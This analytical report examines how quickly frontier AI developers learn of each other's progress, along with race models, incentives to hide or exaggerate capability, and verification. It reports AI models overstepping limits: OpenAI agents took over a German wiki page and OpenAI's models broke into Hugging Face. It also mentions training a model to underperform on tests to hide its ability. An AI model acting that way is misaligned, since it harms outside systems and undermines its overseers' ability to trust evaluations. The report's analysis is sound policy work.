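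Some of what developers hide would be dangerous to reveal. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to hide where they store the weights, who can access them and how their defences work. Details of a new jailbreak are also best shared only with those who can fix it.

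Even people who care only about safety should want some protection for trade secrets. If a developer had to publish the training method behind its lead, its competitors could copy it and the whole field would move faster. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

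A company can stretch these reasons to cover facts that are only embarrassing or commercially awkward. A rival deciding whether to slow down may need to know only whether any of the company's models, released or not, has crossed an agreed threshold. It doesn't need the weights, the training method or details of the company's security. Disclosing this could still affect investors and competitors' plans, but it would help a thief or an imitator very little.

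## How far a rival can advance before others know

Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Competitors learned both figures on 17 September. If one of them had promised to act once AI led 10% of a rival's research, it could not have known at the time that Anthropic had reached that level.

Detection lag is the time between a change at one developer and the point when others are confident enough of it to act. A conditional promise to slow down can have a clear trigger and an honest observer and still fail because the news arrives late. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

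### When rivals could first have known

Anthropic had been releasing related evidence for months. In December, Anthropic (2025) reported that an August survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers found AI was radically changing their work. In its June essay, Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* noted that the score in the experiment on choosing the next research step had been 51% in November 2025, compared with 64% the following April. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was significantly speeding up its research.

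In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set OpenAI targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to AI Productivity. For eleven months, rivals knew this schedule but not whether OpenAI was keeping to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then announced that the company had built the intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also gave the first figures on how much OpenAI's agents were working.

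| What had changed | When it was true | When rivals could read it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chose better next steps than researchers 51% of the time at difficult moments | November 2025 | June 2026 | About 7 months |
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
| OpenAI's agents began to run for more hours than its research staff worked | June 2026 or soon after | 6 September 2026 | Up to 3 months |
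| OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 17 days after the month ended |

The 17-day delay in the last row applies only to the August figure. If Claude's share grew by the same percentage each month, from 1% in mid-February to 26% in mid-August, it grew about 72% a month and passed 10% in late June. A rival waiting for the share to reach 10% would have found out almost three months late. The rival could have guessed sooner, since the June essay made it obvious that Claude was doing a great deal of the coding, but an AI can write most of the code while leading almost none of the research.

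### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

OpenAI added up the hours for which its research organisation's agents ran, divided them into eight-hour workdays and compared the total with the workdays of its human staff. A researcher who keeps four agents running for 6.2 hours has used 3.1 agent-workdays, even if the agents made no progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against treating the number as three extra researchers. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

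Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate the share of research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. This is closer to what a rival would want to know, but it depends on which work the models classify as led by Claude. If the ratings overstate Claude's role, the share is too high, and outsiders don't have the work records to check.

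An agent that watches a training run for 12 hours overnight adds 1.5 workdays to OpenAI's count, but under Anthropic's measure it may not have led any work, because a person planned the run. An agent that thinks of a small experiment, runs it and interprets the result within an hour adds only an eighth of a workday to OpenAI's count, but Anthropic's measure might well count it as having led that work. Because the two measures count different things, converting OpenAI's ratio into a share (3.1 divided by 4.1, or 76%) gives no basis for concluding that OpenAI was almost three times as automated as Anthropic.

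Neither number measures the rate of progress. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but it notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in January that the evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. The autumn's figures were much better, but companies still released them voluntarily, and each chose its own measure.

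### A one-day notice about Astra

OpenAI was far quicker to disclose its concern about the cyber capabilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. Rivals therefore knew within about a day of the conclusion and within several days of the tests.

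This was partly because the question was easier. OpenAI had already defined the threshold and was testing models against it, whereas there was no agreed test for how much research an AI system leads. OpenAI also announced its suspicion before formally designating the model as Critical on 1 September. Waiting for that designation would have delayed the notice by about 25 days. A warning that one model may be dangerous also gives competitors little help in building their own.

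The one day is only the last part of the delay before rivals find out, which starts when an ability appears. Astra presumably had these abilities for some time before OpenAI ran the tests. If a company tests once a month, its rivals can learn of a new ability a month late even if the company publishes every result the next morning.

OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents promptly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence emerged in early September that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

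### How much a rival gains during the lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months on some measure, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a detection lag of *L* months. The formula applies only to a measure that has been doubling fairly steadily, and the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours,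 though it may finish them much faster.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how much a rival would gain at that rate and if AI-led research halved the doubling time.

| Detection lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
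|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Starting from 27 hours, a six-month lag would hide a rise to about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. With the shorter doubling time, it would hide a rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the lag, so it adds much more hidden progress when the lag is already long. If rivals could read them, state reports that arrive every three months would be tolerable at today's pace, but much less so at twice that pace.

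The formula also implies that a rival's unseen gain stays below a factor of k only if the lag is shorter than d × log₂ k. A developer willing to accept an unseen gain of up to a factor of 1.5 can tolerate a lag of about 2.1 months at the present doubling time, or about one month if that time halves. OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post on 18 November, about 2.4 months after the first, which is slightly longer than such a developer could accept.

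How much these growth factors matter depends on what a developer has promised. If it has promised to slow down only while it is ahead, it should worry about a difference in speed. Two companies that both double every 3.6 months each grow by 3.2 times in six months, so neither gains on the other. But if the rival has secretly moved to a 1.8-month doubling time, it grows tenfold in six months and gains on the developer by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.2, or about 3.2. If the promise is instead triggered by a fixed level of danger, the whole tenfold growth counts, whoever is ahead.

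A change in speed is also harder to notice than a change in level. Suppose each measurement of a rival's horizon may be wrong by a factor of 2. If the rival's doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8, its horizon takes 3.6 months to reach twice what it would have been at the old rate. Until then, an observer could mistake the acceleration for measurement error.

Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration showed clearly only when METR included unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and published on 5 November. That is quick for such a large investigation. Even so, a time horizon doubling every 3.6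 months would have grown to about 1.7 times its initial length between the start of the data and when rivals could read the result.

### What a time horizon can and cannot measure

METR's 3.6-month figure describes public models, so the trend inside a company could be faster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may not measure a model until some time after its release, and may skip some releases. A rival relying on METR's chart has to wait for the company to release the model and then for METR to test it.

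Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. METR had too few long tasks to make a more precise estimate, but its newer, harder tasks should reduce this problem.

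The formula uses the doubling time, which is less uncertain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the six-month factor would stay between roughly 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a promise to stop at a particular horizon, say 100 hours, could take effect about four months early or late. A promise based on the growth rate would be less affected. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which has not been tested.

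Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The relationship was close to regular outside that range, which is somewhat reassuring now that horizons run to many hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which each step is equally large. A rival whose horizon has grown 3.2 times is therefore not 3.2 times as capable, and probably nobody could say what "3.2 times as capable" would mean.

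The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of AI research, so a developer whose models have a very long time horizon could still depend on its people for the most important decisions.

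*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on benchmarks with data from real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. A gap is unsurprising, because real work is messier than a test and the projections extrapolate beyond METR's measurements. The slower growth matters more for how far a rival can advance unseen. If the horizon on real research doubles every seven months, a six-month lag in seeing a rival's progress hides a gain of about 1.8 times instead of 3.2.

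These objections make the formula poor at predicting what a rival can do. It is still reasonable for deciding how often developers would need to exchange information, because that depends mostly on the doubling time. A cautious developer would plan for the shorter estimates of that time, since checking too often does less harm than missing a change.

### Whether OpenAI's self-improvement threshold fires too late

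The lag in detecting a trigger starts only once the trigger has been met, and some triggers are met late. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, one sign of Critical self-improvement is several months in which each generation of progress comes five times as fast as in 2024.

Critics object that this is far too late. If "several" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months of ordinary progress before the trigger fires. At a seven-month doubling time, which The Next Web gives for METR's older trend, that means a roughly 20-fold rise in time horizon. If rivals learn of it three months later, the company will have made another 15 months' worth of progress. The calculation assumes that the company jumps straight to a fivefold speed-up and stays there. In practice it would probably pass through smaller speed-ups first, and might well keep accelerating.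 Anthropic's threshold, by comparison, requires only a doubling.

OpenAI's request for several months is reasonable because AI progress is uneven, and one good release can look like a major acceleration. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in that time means a doubling every two months, or about 3.5 times the older pace. But the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which would mean hardly any progress. A trigger that responded to a single jump like this would cause false alarms, and a company that had to stop work for each one would soon look for a way to abandon the trigger.

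This justifies waiting for more than one measurement, but it doesn't justify requiring a fivefold speed-up. A threefold speed-up sustained for three months would produce nine months of ordinary progress, less than a third of the 30 months. The framework's second sign of Critical capability, a superhuman AI research scientist, could appear sooner. But that sign would not help much if the company recognised such a system only from the acceleration it caused. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generation of progress precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether one took a fifth of the time.

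### Whether chips and data centres give earlier warning

One reply to these problems is to track the construction of large data centres, which takes longer than putting a better model to use and can be observed by satellite without the company's permission. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* argues that tracking this construction gives early, concrete signals of how quickly the capacity to develop AI is growing. The detection lag can even be negative, because rivals can see the building site before anyone has trained a model there. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run, however clever its AI researchers are.

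Anthropic's acceleration is good evidence against this reply. According to Globaia, a website summarising METR's findings, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October to AI, though with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Someone counting Anthropic's chips would have seen their number grow at its usual rate while the company's progress roughly doubled in speed.

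Chip counts also would not have shown much of what happened at OpenAI in August. In the week after new security rules restricted work on Astra, the computing power used for models of that class fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. An outside observer could not have told that a major model had been held back, or that work on it had resumed.

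A company can also expand its research computing without buying chips. If it uses 20% of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers, then raises the research share to 40%, its research computing doubles. To notice, a rival would need figures on how the company divides its computing power, which is one of the three measurements Anthropic published in September. Regular figures of that kind would make satellite estimates considerably more useful.

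Another early signal is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage, so a company could report it well before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published their loss trends. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A rival could therefore become much better at AI research through reinforcement learning without any change in its loss.

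## When developers gain by hiding or exaggerating progress

More recent information about a rival's progress improves safety only if the developer that receives it becomes more careful. In a well-known model of an AI race, teams that can see each other's progress may take fewer safety precautions than teams that can't. Conditional promises to slow down make this problem worse because they give developers reasons to mislead one another.

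### Why teams that see each other may take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

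A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and both know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions until the laggard would gain nothing by overtaking. This happens at a safety level of 0.4, which is the lead divided by the enmity. The laggard could then win only by dropping below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.2. With the leader's safety level at 0.4, the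 chance of disaster is 60%.

A team that knows only its own capability has to guess how close its rival is. With two teams, it sets its safety level at its capability divided by (1 + enmity), capped at 1. A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. In a third version of the model, teams don't know even their own capability. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If both know both |
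|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, when each team knows only its own capability, the winner runs a disaster risk above 50% only if both capabilities are below 1, which happens 25% of the time. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the risk exceeds 50% whenever those capabilities are within 0.5 of each other, which happens about 44% of the time. The race is therefore more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities.

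The bottom row shows the reverse. Capabilities never exceed 1 there, so a team that knows only its own capability never feels secure enough to choose complete safety, but a leader that can see it is at least 0.5 ahead does choose it.

Ignorance of all capabilities is never worse than the alternatives, but it is hardly an option any more. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. The difference in risk between them also shrinks as more teams join. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is about 67% in both cases. Having five teams instead of two then affects the risk far more than whether they can see each other's capabilities.

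### What a binding agreement would change

These results assume that each team chooses its safety level alone. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could help teams avoid a race to the bottom, and that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach, but they don't model either possibility.

In the example with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, both developers would gain from a binding agreement. Racing is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, the leader would still win, but its payoff would rise to 1 and the laggard's to 0.5, with no risk of disaster.

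In this model, an agreement to be safe depends on the teams seeing each other's precautions, because a laggard that secretly dropped its safety level to 0.7 would win the race and get 0.7 instead of 0.5. The teams would not need to know each other's capabilities to benefit, because the more capable team wins with or without the agreement. Without an agreement, knowing each other's capabilities can make things worse. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist and Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead both require somebody to judge capabilities as well as precautions.

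Being able to make binding commitments doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### How luck changes the value of information

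In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In this model, a race is "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 60% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, and about 98% of the time at 20.

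When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners. But if they discover they are close, they may abandon their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

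The space race illustrates the danger of rivals seeing that they are close. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and was not hurrying its own. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made the American satellite a priority, and it was in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The space race fits the model well, but South Africa is a weaker example because it was not competing with either superpower to build the first bomb.

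It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research to be less decisive when it is novel than when it refines an existing technology. Developers can now forecast a model's strength to some extent, which suggests that effort converts into performance fairly reliably. If AI-led research also lets a small lead grow by itself, the race could become highly decisive around the time that the promises to slow down are due to take effect. Publishing every developer's exact position could then be dangerous unless the developers had already agreed how to respond.

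Telling a developer that it is behind may also be risky. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's choices in earlier rounds. The participants were not running AI companies, but their behaviour is a reason to doubt that developers who fall behind will calmly give up.

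### When developers can respond to what they see

Two models from 2026 treat the race as a series of decisions, so a firm can slow down and then react if its rival doesn't. Repeated decisions make information much more useful because, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, fear of a renewed race can deter cheating without an enforceable contract.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading AI is ahead of that research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can develop at full speed, pause, or keep level with safety research. Its rival sees its new AI only when the firm deploys it. Before deployment, a firm can therefore race in secret, and it keeps the lead it gains even if the rival then races too.

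The longest lag at which both firms will still pace themselves depends on the danger. In an example with invented numbers, racing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 60% a year and lowers its rival's by 40%. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the model gives these limits on the lag.

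| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 11% | 3 months |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | About 15 months |
| 30% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Seeing a rival's progress sooner matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, the firms would rather race, and if it is high enough, each will pace itself even when it can't see the other. In between, firms can benefit by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator. But the tolerable lag in seeing a rival's progress doubles when the disaster rate rises from 11% to 12%, and nobody can estimate that rate to within a percentage point. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this model, so good visibility makes mutual pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

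*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is less reassuring. It studies firms that can only stop permanently and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can be self-sustaining, because a firm that stops first stays exposed to its rival's progress for too long. Each firm may also fear that its rival is a type that would never stop, whatever happened.

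When a firm fears that its rival may be unwilling to stop, faster news makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both can still stop together if the average delay in news is more than about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster in an unchecked race. At delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 times that period, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, news arrives soon enough that a firm can risk stopping first.

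If the race would bring disaster in five years on average, the bad range of delays would run from nearly three years to nearly twelve. The delays of weeks or months seen in 2026 would be well below it. With these numbers, at least, faster news would do no harm. The example is a better argument against a system in which each developer waits for proof that all the others have stopped.

### Why developers hide or reveal progress without a promise

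Developers had reasons to manage what their rivals knew long before anyone made conditional promises. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider a firm that has privately found a faster way to reach the final product. The firm can patent the method and charge its rival to use it, but the rival would learn from the patent that it is behind. It may then stop looking for the better method and rush to finish with the old one, which makes it less willing to pay for a license.

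Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal a breakthrough when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects "prior use", the right to keep using a secret method that someone else later patents. If the protection is weak or the prize is moderate, they share it. Frontier developers mostly aren't deciding whether to patent their training methods, so the legal details may matter little to them, but the size of the prize clearly matters.

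*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) shows that a leader can gain by revealing its progress even when this helps a rival technically, because disclosure signals commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to give up. An AI developer that announces an impressive internal model might be trying to discourage rivals in this way, or it might just want to attract customers.

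### What each promise rewards

Conditional promises create more specific incentives. The table assumes that each party cares only about its competitive position. That is too cynical for some of the people involved, but it is useful for finding weak points.

| Promise | Who gains from a false belief | The belief that helps them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops competing and assists | A project that wants help | The project is careful and close to AGI |
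| OpenAI stops competing and assists | OpenAI, if it wants to keep competing | The project is careless or far from AGI |
| Anthropic delays when clearly ahead | A rival that wants Anthropic to wait | The rival is far behind |
| Anthropic delays when clearly ahead | Anthropic, if it wants to continue | A rival is close |
| Anthropic matches careful rivals | A rival that wants Anthropic to wait | The rival's safeguards are excellent |
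| OpenAI may relax if a rival is careless | OpenAI, if it wants cheaper safeguards | The rival's safeguards are poor |

A developer seldom needs to lie to escape a promise. Anthropic, for example, could escape its promise just by doubting its lead. Suppose its staff honestly think there is a 15% chance that a competitor is close, and that this would still count as clear evidence of a lead. One ambitious but truthful announcement from the competitor might raise their estimate to 30% and release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic would have little reason to examine the announcement closely.

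A rival that wants Anthropic to wait has a harder task, because silence would only add to the doubt about its progress. It would have to produce convincing evidence that it was far behind, and even that would fail if another competitor really was close. Looking weak would also drive away customers, investors and recruits. A company that is raising money therefore seems unlikely to try this kind of deception, but a well-funded state project with no customers might find it easier.

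A developer may also want to give different rivals different impressions of its progress. If Google DeepMind wanted OpenAI's help, it would gain by seeming close to AGI, but seeming close would free Anthropic from any duty to wait. One public statement could not both get OpenAI's help and keep Anthropic waiting. Public reports are therefore somewhat harder to manipulate than private briefings, where a company can tell each listener something different.

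Similar incentives arise when developers trade a slowdown for help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, this depends on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard could therefore exaggerate the threat it poses to try to get better terms.

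Exaggeration can also backfire, as it did for the Soviet Union. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. The United States sped up instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If a project overstated its progress to get OpenAI's help, developers that had not promised such help could likewise take fright and speed up.

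### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a developer gains 10 from a false report and the penalty for being caught is 40. If the probability of detection is q, it gains 10 − 40q on average by lying. The penalty deters a developer that cares only about this average if q is above 10/40, or 25%. In general, the probability of detection must exceed the gain divided by the penalty.

This assumes that a developer caught lying keeps what it gained. If detection also cancels the gain, lying is worth 10(1 − q) − 40q, and q needs to exceed only 20% to deter it. In an AI race the gain may be impossible to cancel, because a rival can't recover the six months it spent waiting.

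Late detection weakens the penalty. If the developer expects a delay that halves the punishment's weight, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two governments choosing whether to pause or advance, likewise finds that deterrence needs more monitoring when being caught late harms the cheater less. In that model, the benefit each government gets from cooperating also limits how much it will pay for verification.

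A larger penalty can deter lying even when inspectors catch fewer lies, but it also increases the harm from false accusations. With a penalty of 400, inspectors would need to catch only 2.5% of lies. If they wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers, however, a developer who reports honestly loses 2 on average when the penalty is 40, and 20 when it is 400. Few developers would volunteer a report on those terms. Heavy penalties therefore work best where reporting is compulsory or inspectors rarely make mistakes.

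California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to deter a developer that could gain $100 million from a false statement, even if detection were certain. Lost customers, resignations and lawsuits could cost the developer much more, but only if the lie became public.

### What is hard to fake

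A working model is the best evidence that a developer is as advanced as it says. If outsiders choose new tasks and run the tests, a developer can't easily pass without the ability it claims. It might still cheat by training on similar tasks or having people secretly help the model, so the testers need some control over the test conditions.

A developer can't prove that it is far behind with a comparable demonstration, because it could show testers a weak model while hiding a strong one, or train a strong model to do badly on the test. To rule this out, an inspector would have to look for other models and account for most of the company's computing power. False claims to be ahead are therefore much easier to expose than false claims to be behind, which is a problem for Anthropic's promise to delay.

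Inspections can help detect both hidden and exaggerated progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the aim of making it difficult to lie without getting caught. It considers governments that might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading inspectors. Companies have less money and fewer spies, and their employees may object to lying. An auditor who compares computing records, research logs and staff interviews would force a dishonest company to falsify all of them consistently, but would add much less if shown only documents the company selected.

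Securities law discourages some false statements, mainly exaggerations, because investors can sue and regulators can bring charges. A company that falsely tells investors it has automated its research is taking a serious legal risk. Keeping quiet about a breakthrough is usually less risky, since American law does not generally treat silence as fraud unless there is a duty to disclose. Vague forecasts are also hard to punish. If a chief executive says that AGI is two years away and it takes five, it will be hard to prove that the executive never believed the forecast.

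### Documented cases

No public case seems to prove that a frontier developer lied about its progress to get a rival to slow down, offer help or relax its own safeguards. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because few developers have made promises that a lie could exploit, and outsiders would struggle to detect a lie about an unreleased model.

The clearest findings of deception about AI concern smaller companies. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had made false claims about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had said the app completed purchases using AI when people were doing almost all of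 the work by hand. The SEC's findings and the prosecutors' allegations both concern companies overstating their use of AI to attract money, which is also the most obvious temptation for a frontier developer.

Large developers have presented their models misleadingly. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond to speech and live video. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, though it did disclose that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. In April 2025, Meta promoted the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's small print indicated, and the version Meta released ranked much lower. Both cases were marketing, and neither is proven fraud, but a competitor that relied on the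 video or the ranking would have overestimated what the company had released.

Withholding information is much more common, and developers often do it openly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. For about seven months, most outsiders did not know how capable OpenAI's best model was. OpenAI used that period partly for safety testing, and it had not promised to tell rivals about the model sooner.

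Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research were also open. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki page is more troubling because outsiders could not tell that anything was missing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to mislead competitors about its progress. In all three cases, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have lacked important facts, and punishing false reports would not have revealed them.

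## Two slowdowns that did not wait for rivals

False reports about rivals can't mislead a developer that has decided to slow down regardless of what those rivals do. OpenAI slowed part of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November. Neither made its decision conditional on a matching promise from anyone else.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI slowed down after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and gather evidence that they were aligned, meaning they acted as their developers intended.

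| What OpenAI slowed | When | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research with code execution or internet tools | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Limited code execution fairly soon, then other work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training, after the two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of 18 August | OpenAI gave no date |
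| Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity | Still paused on 18 August | Each project once it met the new security standard |
| Training of the most advanced models, for a second time | Late September | Training, on 1 October |

Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reports Altman as saying that no single event led to the pause, and that several findings had together shown "various degrees of misalignment". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing once a model was Critical. The trigger was its own model's capabilities, so OpenAI could act without knowing anything about its rivals.

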